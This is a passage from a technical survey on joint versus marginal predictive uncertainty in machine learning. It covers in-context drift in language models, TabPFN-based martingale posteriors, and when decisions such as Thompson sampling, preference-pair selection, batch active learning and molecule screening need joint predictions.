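The causal mask also requires much less computation for long continuations. An item's representation never changes after the transformer computes it, so the software can store and reuse it, and the work of generating $T$ items grows as $T^2$. With the order-invariant mask, each new item changes the representations of all the earlier ones, so the work grows as $T^3$.

### Drift in language models

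Language models aren't trained specifically for exchangeable data, but people use them to predict from lists of examples in a prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. To decide whether to stop early, the company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results many times. If the model's predictions satisfy the martingale condition, generating some patients' results first doesn't change the prediction for any other patient on average. If they don't, the predicted outcome for patient 100 may depend on whether the model generates it before or after the outcome for patient 51.

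Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They checked whether the average generated value stayed the same along the continuation, and whether each value was as strongly related to distant later values as to the next one. In an exchangeable model, the covariance between any two future outcomes is the same. They compared the results with the range expected from an exact Bayesian model:

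| Data in the prompt | Generated items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 | Mostly within the range, except for GPT-4 |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 | Frequent departures |
| 100 normally distributed numbers | 50 | Clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patient records in words | 40 | Departures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured how the spread of the continuations changed as the prompt grew. GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. Uncertainty shrank more slowly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 than in a Bayesian model, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the larger GPT-3, possibly because they were further trained to follow instructions.

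Models fail on long continuations partly because the chance of at least one mistake grows with length. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The mistake then stays in the prompt and can affect every later prediction. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most of their tests short and removed outliers, so the failures they report aren't just the result of a few continuations that went wrong.

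These results rule out Bayesian inference with a model in which order is irrelevant. They don't rule out a Bayesian model that allows for order, and lists of numbers in ordinary text often follow a pattern. That possibility doesn't help the company, which knows that the order of its patients means nothing and needs predictions that reflect this. The models tested are several generations old, so the results don't show whether current ones drift in the same way.

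### TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer for tabular data that researchers trained on a huge variety of artificial data sets, specifically to approximate a posterior predictive. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the label of another row without retraining. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that its uncertainty depends closely on the process that generated the artificial data. *TabCUQ* (2026) adds that a trained network of this kind can miss the exact posterior predictive because of limits on the network, the amount of training data and the optimisation.

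TabPFN gives only a marginal prediction for each row. Recovering the dependence between rows requires examining how its predictions change when new rows are added.

In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) apply predictive resampling to TabPFN. TabPFN predicts labels but not inputs, so each step copies the inputs of a random existing row, samples a label from TabPFN's prediction, and adds the new row to the table. After 500 steps, they fit a linear or logistic regression to the enlarged table. Repeating the whole procedure 100 times gives a distribution over the regression coefficients.

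They tested it in 30 settings, each with 100 data sets. The table below gives a selection of the results, with the share of data sets in which a nominal 95% region contained the true coefficients. The number in brackets is the total variance of the coefficients, which is smaller for more precise answers:

| Data | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Large-sample normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
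| Artificial, linear | 100% (0.45) | 55% (0.09) | 100% (1.31) |
| Concrete strength | 91% (0.06) | 80% (0.05) | 100% (0.10) |
| Abalone | 97% (0.95) | 66% (0.69) | 98% (1.64) |
| Artificial, yes-or-no | 84% (1.30) | 83% (1.96) | 96% (1.53) |
| Wine, several classes | 93% (11.0) | 79% (39.8) | 91% (26.3) |

TabMGP was the most consistent on real data, often with small regions. Its coverage was too low in some classification problems, falling to 78% on one artificial data set. The researchers also report that it beat ordinary Bayesian inference, but in their main comparison they estimated the Bayesian prior from the same data. This counts the data twice and roughly halves the variance, so the Bayesian method's 9% coverage on the wine data is not good evidence against Bayesian inference.

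TabPFN does not seem to satisfy the martingale condition. When Ng and colleagues added up its departures from the condition over 1,000 steps, the total kept growing, though they could not distinguish real drift from rounding errors. They argue that the condition is stricter than necessary and recommend checking directly that the coefficients settle. The coefficients took 500 steps to settle in most settings and up to 1,000 in the rest.

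Each continuation took about 70 seconds for classification and 200 for regression, so running 100 of them one after another would take roughly two hours for classification and five and a half for regression. The tests used version 2 of TabPFN, which was trained only on artificial data. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, lists TabMGP among TabPFN's applications.

### Avoiding long continuations

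To avoid drift and reduce computation, Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, use TabPFN only for the first prediction. After that, a simple formula shifts a small and shrinking share of the probability towards each sampled outcome, which satisfies the martingale condition exactly.

Stopping early makes the spread too small. In the normal example with 200 observations, stopping after 1,000 generated outcomes makes intervals 9% too narrow. With ten input features, Nagler and Rügamer's intervals would be almost 40% too narrow, because their updates shrink more slowly and more of the total change comes after the cutoff. The updates shrink more slowly because learning a whole function takes more data than learning one average. Nagler and Rügamer know the size of this error in advance and enlarge the updates to compensate,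 so 50 steps are enough.

On eight real data sets, their nominal 90% intervals for a high quantile contained it 79% to 99% of the time, compared with 57% to 90% for an ordinary bootstrap of TabPFN. Computing the intervals took 5 to 21 seconds per data set. The true quantiles were unknown, so the researchers substituted predictions from TabPFN trained on the other 80% of the data. This test would miss any error that the intervals shared with those predictions.

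Nagler and Rügamer's method also handles each input separately. It describes repeated outcomes at one input but, like evidential networks, not how outcomes at two different inputs are related. They suggest adding a dependence model based on the distance between inputs.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, get the missing covariances without generating any data. They feed the observed rows to TabPFN one at a time and record how its predictions move. Let $\mathbf{P}_k$ contain the predicted probabilities at several inputs after $k$ rows, and let $\boldsymbol\Delta_k = \mathbf{P}_k - \mathbf{P}_{k-1}$. In the standard case, the estimated covariance matrix of the unknown true probabilities is

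$$\frac1n \mathbf{V}_n, \qquad \mathbf{V}_n = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^n k^2\, \boldsymbol\Delta_k \boldsymbol\Delta_k^\top.$$

If the same rows tended to raise or lower the predictions at two inputs together, the covariance for those inputs is positive. It equals the covariance between their yes-or-no outcomes, because the outcomes are independent given the true probabilities.

The normal example shows why past movements of the average can replace future ones. The $k$th outcome moves the average by $1/k$ of its distance from the previous average, so multiplying the movement by $k$ recovers that distance. The mean of the squared distances is close to $\tau^2$, so dividing it by $n$ gives approximately the posterior variance, $\tau^2/n$.

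This takes only $n$ passes through TabPFN. Fortini and colleagues applied it to survey data on 753 people and computed a band for the probability of being in the labour force at every level of family income at once, which requires the covariances between the probabilities at different income levels. They report that coverage comes close to its nominal level as the table grows. Their theorem replaces the martingale condition with a weaker one that allows drift as long as it tends to cancel out. But they checked that condition on a small transformer trained on coin tosses, not on TabPFN.

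The result depends on the order of the rows, even if the final predictions don't. It is also a large-sample approximation and works poorly for rare events. With 1,000 failure-free trials and Laplace's rule, the formula gives the failure rate a standard deviation of 0.0005, half the exact value of 0.0010. The normal approximation also puts nearly 2% of its probability on failure rates below zero.

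## Which decisions need joint predictions

Estimating how predictions depend on each other takes extra networks, extra labels or thousands of generated outcomes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what someone will do with the predictions.

### When single predictions are enough

Suppose someone chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward that is a sum of terms, each depending on one outcome. Expectations add, so for any joint prediction $p$ with marginals $p_i$,

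$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m r_i(a, Y_i)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_p\big[r_i(a, Y_i)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^m \sum_{y} p_i(y)\, r_i(a, y).$$

Only the marginals appear on the right-hand side, so two forecasters with the same marginals rank all the actions identically, however much they disagree about how the outcomes depend on each other. A decision about a single outcome is the case $m = 1$.

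Marginal predictions are enough for a spam filter with a fixed penalty for each mistake. They are also enough for a clinic that can test only ten of a thousand patients and wants to find as many cases as possible. Testing one patient may leave no test for another, but the expected number of cases found is still the sum of the tested patients' probabilities, so the clinic should test the ten patients with the highest probabilities. The clinic needs joint predictions if it instead wants the best chance of finding at least one case, or if it has 15 beds and wants to know the probability that more than 15 patients will need one. It also needs them if it can test five patients first and use the results to choose the other five.

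In *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning applications need independent predictions more often than joint ones. Their method widens the prior over a network's weights for inputs far from the training data. They note that the joint prediction then differs from the product of single predictions, although shared weights would also make the two differ in an ordinary Bayesian neural network. Their example of a task that calls for joint prediction is predicting a student's score when the school normalises scores over the whole class.

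They offer this as an opinion and did not survey applications. The claim is plausible if one counts predictions, since most classifiers handle items one at a time. But people often find new uses for predictions after a model is finished, such as adding up the pixel values of a carbon map.

### Two films for an unknown viewer

Wen and colleagues give a small example in which marginals lead to the wrong choice. A service recommends two of four films to a viewer, who is equally likely to be either of two types. The chances that the viewer enjoys each film are:

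| Viewer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The service wants the viewer to enjoy at least one film. Films 3 and 4 have the best single scores, but a viewer of any type has a 0.27 × 0.50 = 13% chance of disliking both. With films 1 and 2, that chance is about 1 in 22,000, because each type of viewer is almost certain to enjoy one of them.

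A service that multiplies its single predictions would still recommend the wrong pair, films 3 and 4, even if it aimed for the viewer to enjoy at least one film. It would put the chance of disliking both at 15% for that pair and 25% for films 1 and 2. Films 3 and 4 would be the right choice if the service only wanted to maximise the number of films enjoyed, since the viewer would enjoy an average of 1.23 of them, against 1.00 for films 1 and 2.

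Wen and colleagues admit that the example's point is fairly obvious. As with the coins, the dependence that matters comes entirely from not knowing the viewer's type.

### A limit on the lost reward

A good joint prediction guarantees a good decision, whatever the reward is. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the exact joint posterior predictive and $Q$ an approximation, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Switching from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. At worst, $Q$ overrates a poor action by $\delta$ and underrates the best one by $\delta$, so someone who picks the action that looks best under $Q$ loses at most $2\delta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds $\delta$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)/2}$. Together these give the bound that Wen and colleagues prove:

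$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; 2\delta \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 0.2, and 0.0002 nats limits it to 0.02. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the loss. In the film example, the product prediction for the four films has a divergence of 0.75 nats, which gives a bound of 1.22, but the actual loss is 0.13. A small divergence is therefore enough for good decisions, but decisions can still be good when the divergence is large.

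The bound is also hard to apply to a real neural network, because nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive. Joint log loss on test data can rank models, but, as Wen and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how large a model's divergence is.

### Perfect marginals, random choices

No such guarantee exists for marginals. Osband and colleagues prove, in their work on epistemic neural networks, that someone with perfect marginal predictions can do no better than a person who chooses at random. Their example uses the fixed coin. There are $m$ outcomes, where $m$ is even, and each outcome $y_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$. All of them are the same, and both signs are equally likely. An action is a list of $m$ signs, $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and its reward is

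$$r(a, y) = 1 - \left(\frac1m \sum_{t=1}^m a_t y_t\right)^2.$$

This is like hedging, where the $y_t$ are price movements, the $a_t$ are bets on a rise or a fall, and the reward is highest when gains and losses cancel.

The outcomes are independent under the product prediction, so the sum has a mean of zero and a variance of $m$ for every list of signs. The expected reward is therefore $1 - 1/m$ for all $2^m$ actions, and a forecaster who relies on the product has no reason to prefer any of them.

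In fact the outcomes are all the same, so the sum is plus or minus $\sum_t a_t$. A list with equal numbers of plus and minus signs always earns 1, a list of identical signs always earns 0, and a random list earns $1 - 1/m$ on average.

The shortfall from choosing at random is 0.5 for two outcomes, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred, so in this example it nearly disappears for long lists. But that depends on how the forecaster breaks ties. If the reward also includes a tiny bonus for each plus sign, the forecaster with perfect marginals has a reason to choose all plus signs, which is the worst possible hedge and loses almost the entire reward however large $m$ is.

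### Learning from one example at a time

Some systems make only one prediction at a time, and their total score is the sum of the separate scores. Marginals are enough for making each prediction, but not for learning from the outcomes. For example, a learner using Laplace's rule gives the next coin toss a 1/2 chance of heads both before any tosses and after 500 heads in 1,000. If the next toss lands heads, the probability should rise to 2/3 in the first case and 0.5005 in the second. A learner that stored only the number 1/2 wouldn't have enough information to choose between these updates.

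The joint prediction for two tosses contains the missing information, since it gives two heads a probability of 0.333 in the first case and 0.250 in the second. This idea underlies the theorem from Wen and colleagues, described earlier, about systems that update their parameters from the newest example alone. If the stored parameters and each new outcome are enough to produce every later prediction, one could feed in imagined outcomes and multiply the resulting predictions. By the chain rule, the product is a joint prediction, so the parameters must already have contained the information for it. A system can avoid this requirement by storing all its data and retraining, but that becomes impractical as the data accumulate.

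### Thompson sampling

Joint predictions matter more when a learner's choices determine what it observes. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ actions and sees only that action's reward. It has to balance using the action that looks best against trying others that may be better. Thompson sampling, mentioned earlier, does this in three steps:

1. Draw one possible set of average rewards, covering every action, from the posterior.
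2. Take the action with the highest average reward in that draw.
3. Update the posterior with the reward received, and repeat.

Each action's chance of being chosen therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one.

Wen and colleagues describe a bandit in which all actions but one are fair coins that pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The remaining action is a fixed coin, which pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. With 1,000 actions, the best policy is to try the fixed coin first, and its average regret is 0.25. Thompson sampling draws "always 1" for the fixed coin half the time, so it tries that coin within two rounds on average, and its average regret is 0.5. The marginal predictions are the same for all 1,000 actions, so a learner that has only those must pick at random until it finds the fixed coin. This takes 1,000 rounds on average, and its average regret is 250.

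Dependence between different actions also matters. Suppose a safe action pays 0.7 on average, and 100 risky actions share a single unknown average, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A joint draw gives all the risky actions the same value, so the learner picks one of them 30% of the time. If it draws a separate value for each, at least one almost always exceeds 0.7, so the learner keeps picking risky actions. Because it treats them as unrelated, a low payoff from one doesn't lower its estimates for the others.

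For yes-or-no rewards, Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are sufficient. Their version of Thompson sampling simulates $m$ outcomes for each action and infers the average rewards from those. If the joint prediction of the simulated outcomes is always within an expected KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the exact one, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 K T \ln K} \;+\; \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2m}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right) T.$$

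The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The others are the regret added per round by simulating only finitely many outcomes and by predicting them imperfectly. With ten actions, reducing each of those terms to 0.05 would take 20,000 simulated outcomes per action and a divergence of at most 0.00125 nats over all the outcomes jointly. These requirements are far too strict to show how accurate a practical system needs to be.

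### The Neural Testbed bandit

Osband and colleagues tested the connection between predictions and decisions with neural networks. They chose 1,000 actions at random from a 50-dimensional space and used a random network to set each action's chance of reward. The learners used Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps and differed only in the method that supplied the draws. They compared six of the seven methods from the Testbed, leaving out stochastic gradient MCMC because it was too slow to update at every step.

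Methods with better joint predictions of ten labels on the original two-dimensional Testbed had clearly lower regret. Regret was not significantly correlated with the quality of marginal predictions. The pattern of regret across methods stayed similar when the researchers changed the width or activation function of the networks that generated the rewards. Encouragingly, a test with two input dimensions predicted performance on problems with 50.

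The lack of correlation between marginal scores and regret does not show that the quality of marginals is unimportant, because the six methods' marginal scores on the Testbed all lay between 0.128 and 0.130, which left hardly any variation to correlate with regret. The result does show that methods with equally good marginals can make very different decisions. However, the two methods with the best joint scores, hypermodels and ensembles with prior functions, have much in common, and six methods are too few to separate the effect of joint accuracy from other features those two share.

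### Choosing which answers to compare

The largest recent test of this kind of exploration involves language models, which developers often train on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to predict the choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with high predicted rewards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used an epistemic neural network as the reward model, with 100 small networks and 100 fixed prior functions on top of a shared language model.

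For each prompt, their system wrote 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. For every pair, it used each of the 100 networks to compute the probability that a person would prefer the first response, and it asked for feedback on the pair whose probability varied most across the networks. The system has to use the same network for both responses in a pair. Suppose the error in each response's estimated reward has a variance of 1. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.99, as they might for paraphrases, the difference between the rewards has a variance of 0.02. With a different network for each response, the variance would be 2, and the system would waste questions on paraphrases. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

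This system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its feedback on responses from the original model, while the new system updated both models as feedback arrived. A version with these updates but no uncertainty estimates also did much better than the standard method, so only part of the tenfold gain comes from choosing informative pairs. A larger model simulated all the human choices. The researchers also project a thousandfold gain with a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

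The system uses dependence within a pair but not between prompts. It sends questions in batches of 64 and picks each pair separately, so two prompts in a batch could lead to nearly the same question.

### Exploration without Thompson sampling

*Optimism* is an alternative to Thompson sampling. The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, so a marginal prediction isn't enough to set it. A fair coin and a fixed coin have the same marginal, but only the fixed coin should get a bonus. A joint prediction over repeated outcomes of a single action is enough to set that action's bonus.

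Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, apply optimism to programs that learn by trial and error over many steps. The learnable part of their epistemic neural network cancels a fixed prior function in familiar situations, and they treat any remainder as a sign of novelty. Their bonus sums the size of this remainder over the situations the program is predicted to reach. Because the bonus is a sum, its average over the epistemic index doesn't depend on how the errors in different situations are related.

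The researchers also tried adding the remainders with their signs, which keeps the full distribution over possible long-term values. Adding their sizes worked better, and the finished method explored more effectively than strong existing methods. This is evidence that a program can explore well without modelling the dependence between situations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling that dependence, because positive and negative remainders partly cancel when added with their signs, which also changes the strength of the bonus.

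The choice of prior function still mattered. In a simple regression test, an ensemble of ten plain networks gave predictions with little uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of training data, and so did an epistemic network with the usual random prior. A prior made of random cosine waves, which approximates a Gaussian process, kept the predictions uncertain there.

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to produce the draws that Thompson sampling needs. *PFN-TS* gets them from a pretrained sequence model. It avoids generating long continuations by tracking how the model's predicted average changes as the model receives more of the past rewards. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* trains a single network on random versions of the data distribution. Each version gives one possible set of long-term values, which the program can act on consistently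 over many steps.

### Counting the same information twice

In active learning, retraining after every label is slow, so people usually request labels in batches. BALD, a common score for unlabelled examples, measures how much information an example's label would give about the model's parameters. The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the highest-scoring examples, but adding up their scores counts shared information more than once. The excess is the total correlation of the labels, which is also the expected loss from multiplying their single predictions.

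Suppose two photographs are near-copies, and labelling either one is like tossing the same fixed coin, which gives 0.693 nats of information. Labelling a third, unrelated photograph is like tossing the coin of unknown bias, which gives 0.193 nats. Adding the separate scores favours the two copies, with 1.386 nats against 0.886 for one copy and the third photograph. But the second copy's label adds nothing new, so the two copies together give only 0.693 nats, and the pair that includes the third photograph is the better choice at 0.886.

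BatchBALD, the 2019 method from Kirsch and colleagues, scores the batch as a whole. Trying every possible batch would take too long, so the method starts with the best single example and keeps adding the one that contributes most to the joint information. Because each addition helps less as the batch grows, a theorem guarantees that the result has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. This guarantee assumes that the information is computed exactly, but a handful of dropout masks gives only an estimate.

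To test it, Kirsch and colleagues made three slightly noisy copies of every image in a set of handwritten digits. With batches of ten, adding up single scores did worse than choosing images at random, while BatchBALD coped well with the copies. More copies made the single-score method worse still. The gains were smaller on ordinary data:

| Task | Batch size | Labels needed, single scores | Labels needed, BatchBALD |
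|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 90% accuracy | 10 | 120 | 90 |
| Digits, 95% accuracy | 10 | 250 | 200 |
| Photographs (CINIC-10), 59% accuracy | 10 | 1,330 | 1,170 |

These are medians over six runs. On the digits, BatchBALD with batches of ten needed only slightly more labels than choosing images one at a time. On a harder set of letters and digits with 47 classes, the single-score method did no better than random choice, even with batches of five, and BatchBALD did better than both.

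One can also avoid redundant batches without a joint prediction. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how models learn from people's corrections to image outlines, notes that marginals alone don't determine the joint distribution of a batch of labels, and describes an alternative that spreads the batch evenly over the space of inputs. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of how materials respond to loads, combined each example's own uncertainty score with a rule that keeps the chosen examples apart. Batches of three or four did about as well as choosing one example at a time. The researchers didn't try larger batches, because finding examples that are all uncertain and all different gets harder as the batch grows.

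Better scoring can't remove every disadvantage of working in batches. *GATTA* (2026), which selects nodes of a network for labelling, found that with the same number of labels, accuracy fell steadily as batches grew. It attributes this to having fewer chances to update the model. A joint prediction can account for what the labels in a batch are likely to share, but the batch is chosen before any of its labels arrive.

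### Choosing molecules to test

Drug researchers also work in batches, since making and testing molecules one by one would take too long. They usually want at least one excellent molecule, so the reward depends on the best result in the batch and not on the sum. Suppose two molecules each have a predicted potency of 7 with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected potency of the better one is

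$$7 + \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{\pi}}.$$

Suppose a model predicts a value of 7 for each of two molecules, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the better molecule is 7 if the errors are identical, 7.56 if they are independent and 7.80 if they are exactly opposite. Choosing a batch to maximise the expected best result therefore means avoiding molecules that are likely to fail together.

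Wang-Henderson and colleagues, whose tests of epinet prior networks came up earlier, used this rule to search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. Their collection had 46,000 molecules. About 13,000 were known inhibitors with measured potencies, and the rest were computer-generated, with potencies drawn from a Gaussian process. Each search started with 100 molecules unlike the most potent one and then chose 25 more in each of 50 rounds, retraining the model every time. The table gives the average potency of the ten best molecules found, as a fraction of the highest in the collection, over 20 runs. Potency is on a logarithmic scale, so the last column converts it to how much less of the drug one would need than with molecules found at random:

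| Model and selection rule | Potency of ten best | Reduction in dose |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 | 1.0 times |
| Single network, highest predictions | 0.869 | 2.8 times |
| Epinet with linear prior, expected best | 0.897 | 5.9 times |
| Epinet with random cosine prior, expected best | 0.904 | 7.1 times |
| Epinet with pretrained prior, expected best | 0.913 | 9.0 times |

The best epinet found a molecule as potent as the single network's best in a fifth as many rounds. Choosing the batch most likely to contain the best molecule in the whole collection worked almost as well as maximising the expected best result.

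The single network has no uncertainty estimates, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of joint predictions. Some of the gain may come from trying uncertain molecules. A better control would be the same epinet with a new epistemic index for each molecule. This would remove only the dependence between predictions, so the rule would no longer steer the selection away from near-copies.

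The differences between the three epinets are more informative. Epinets with the kinds of prior network that had better joint log losses in the earlier tests also found better molecules here. The pretrained prior had an advantage, though, because it was trained on the same kind of random function that set the potencies of the computer-generated molecules.

A second experiment used laboratory measurements for 50,000 molecules from the company's own library, with ten rounds of 50 molecules. In the first round, both batch rules found a stronger binder than the single network found in all ten rounds. Results got worse when the researchers cut the epinet's draws from 5,000 to 100 or 10. They found that the number of draws needed to estimate the expected best result reliably grows roughly with the square of the batch size. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks would provide only ten draws,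 while an epinet can produce 5,000 draws for all 50,000 molecules in 13 seconds on one graphics processor. *TerraBind* (2026), a later system for predicting how strongly molecules bind, uses the same selection rule with about 1,000 draws.
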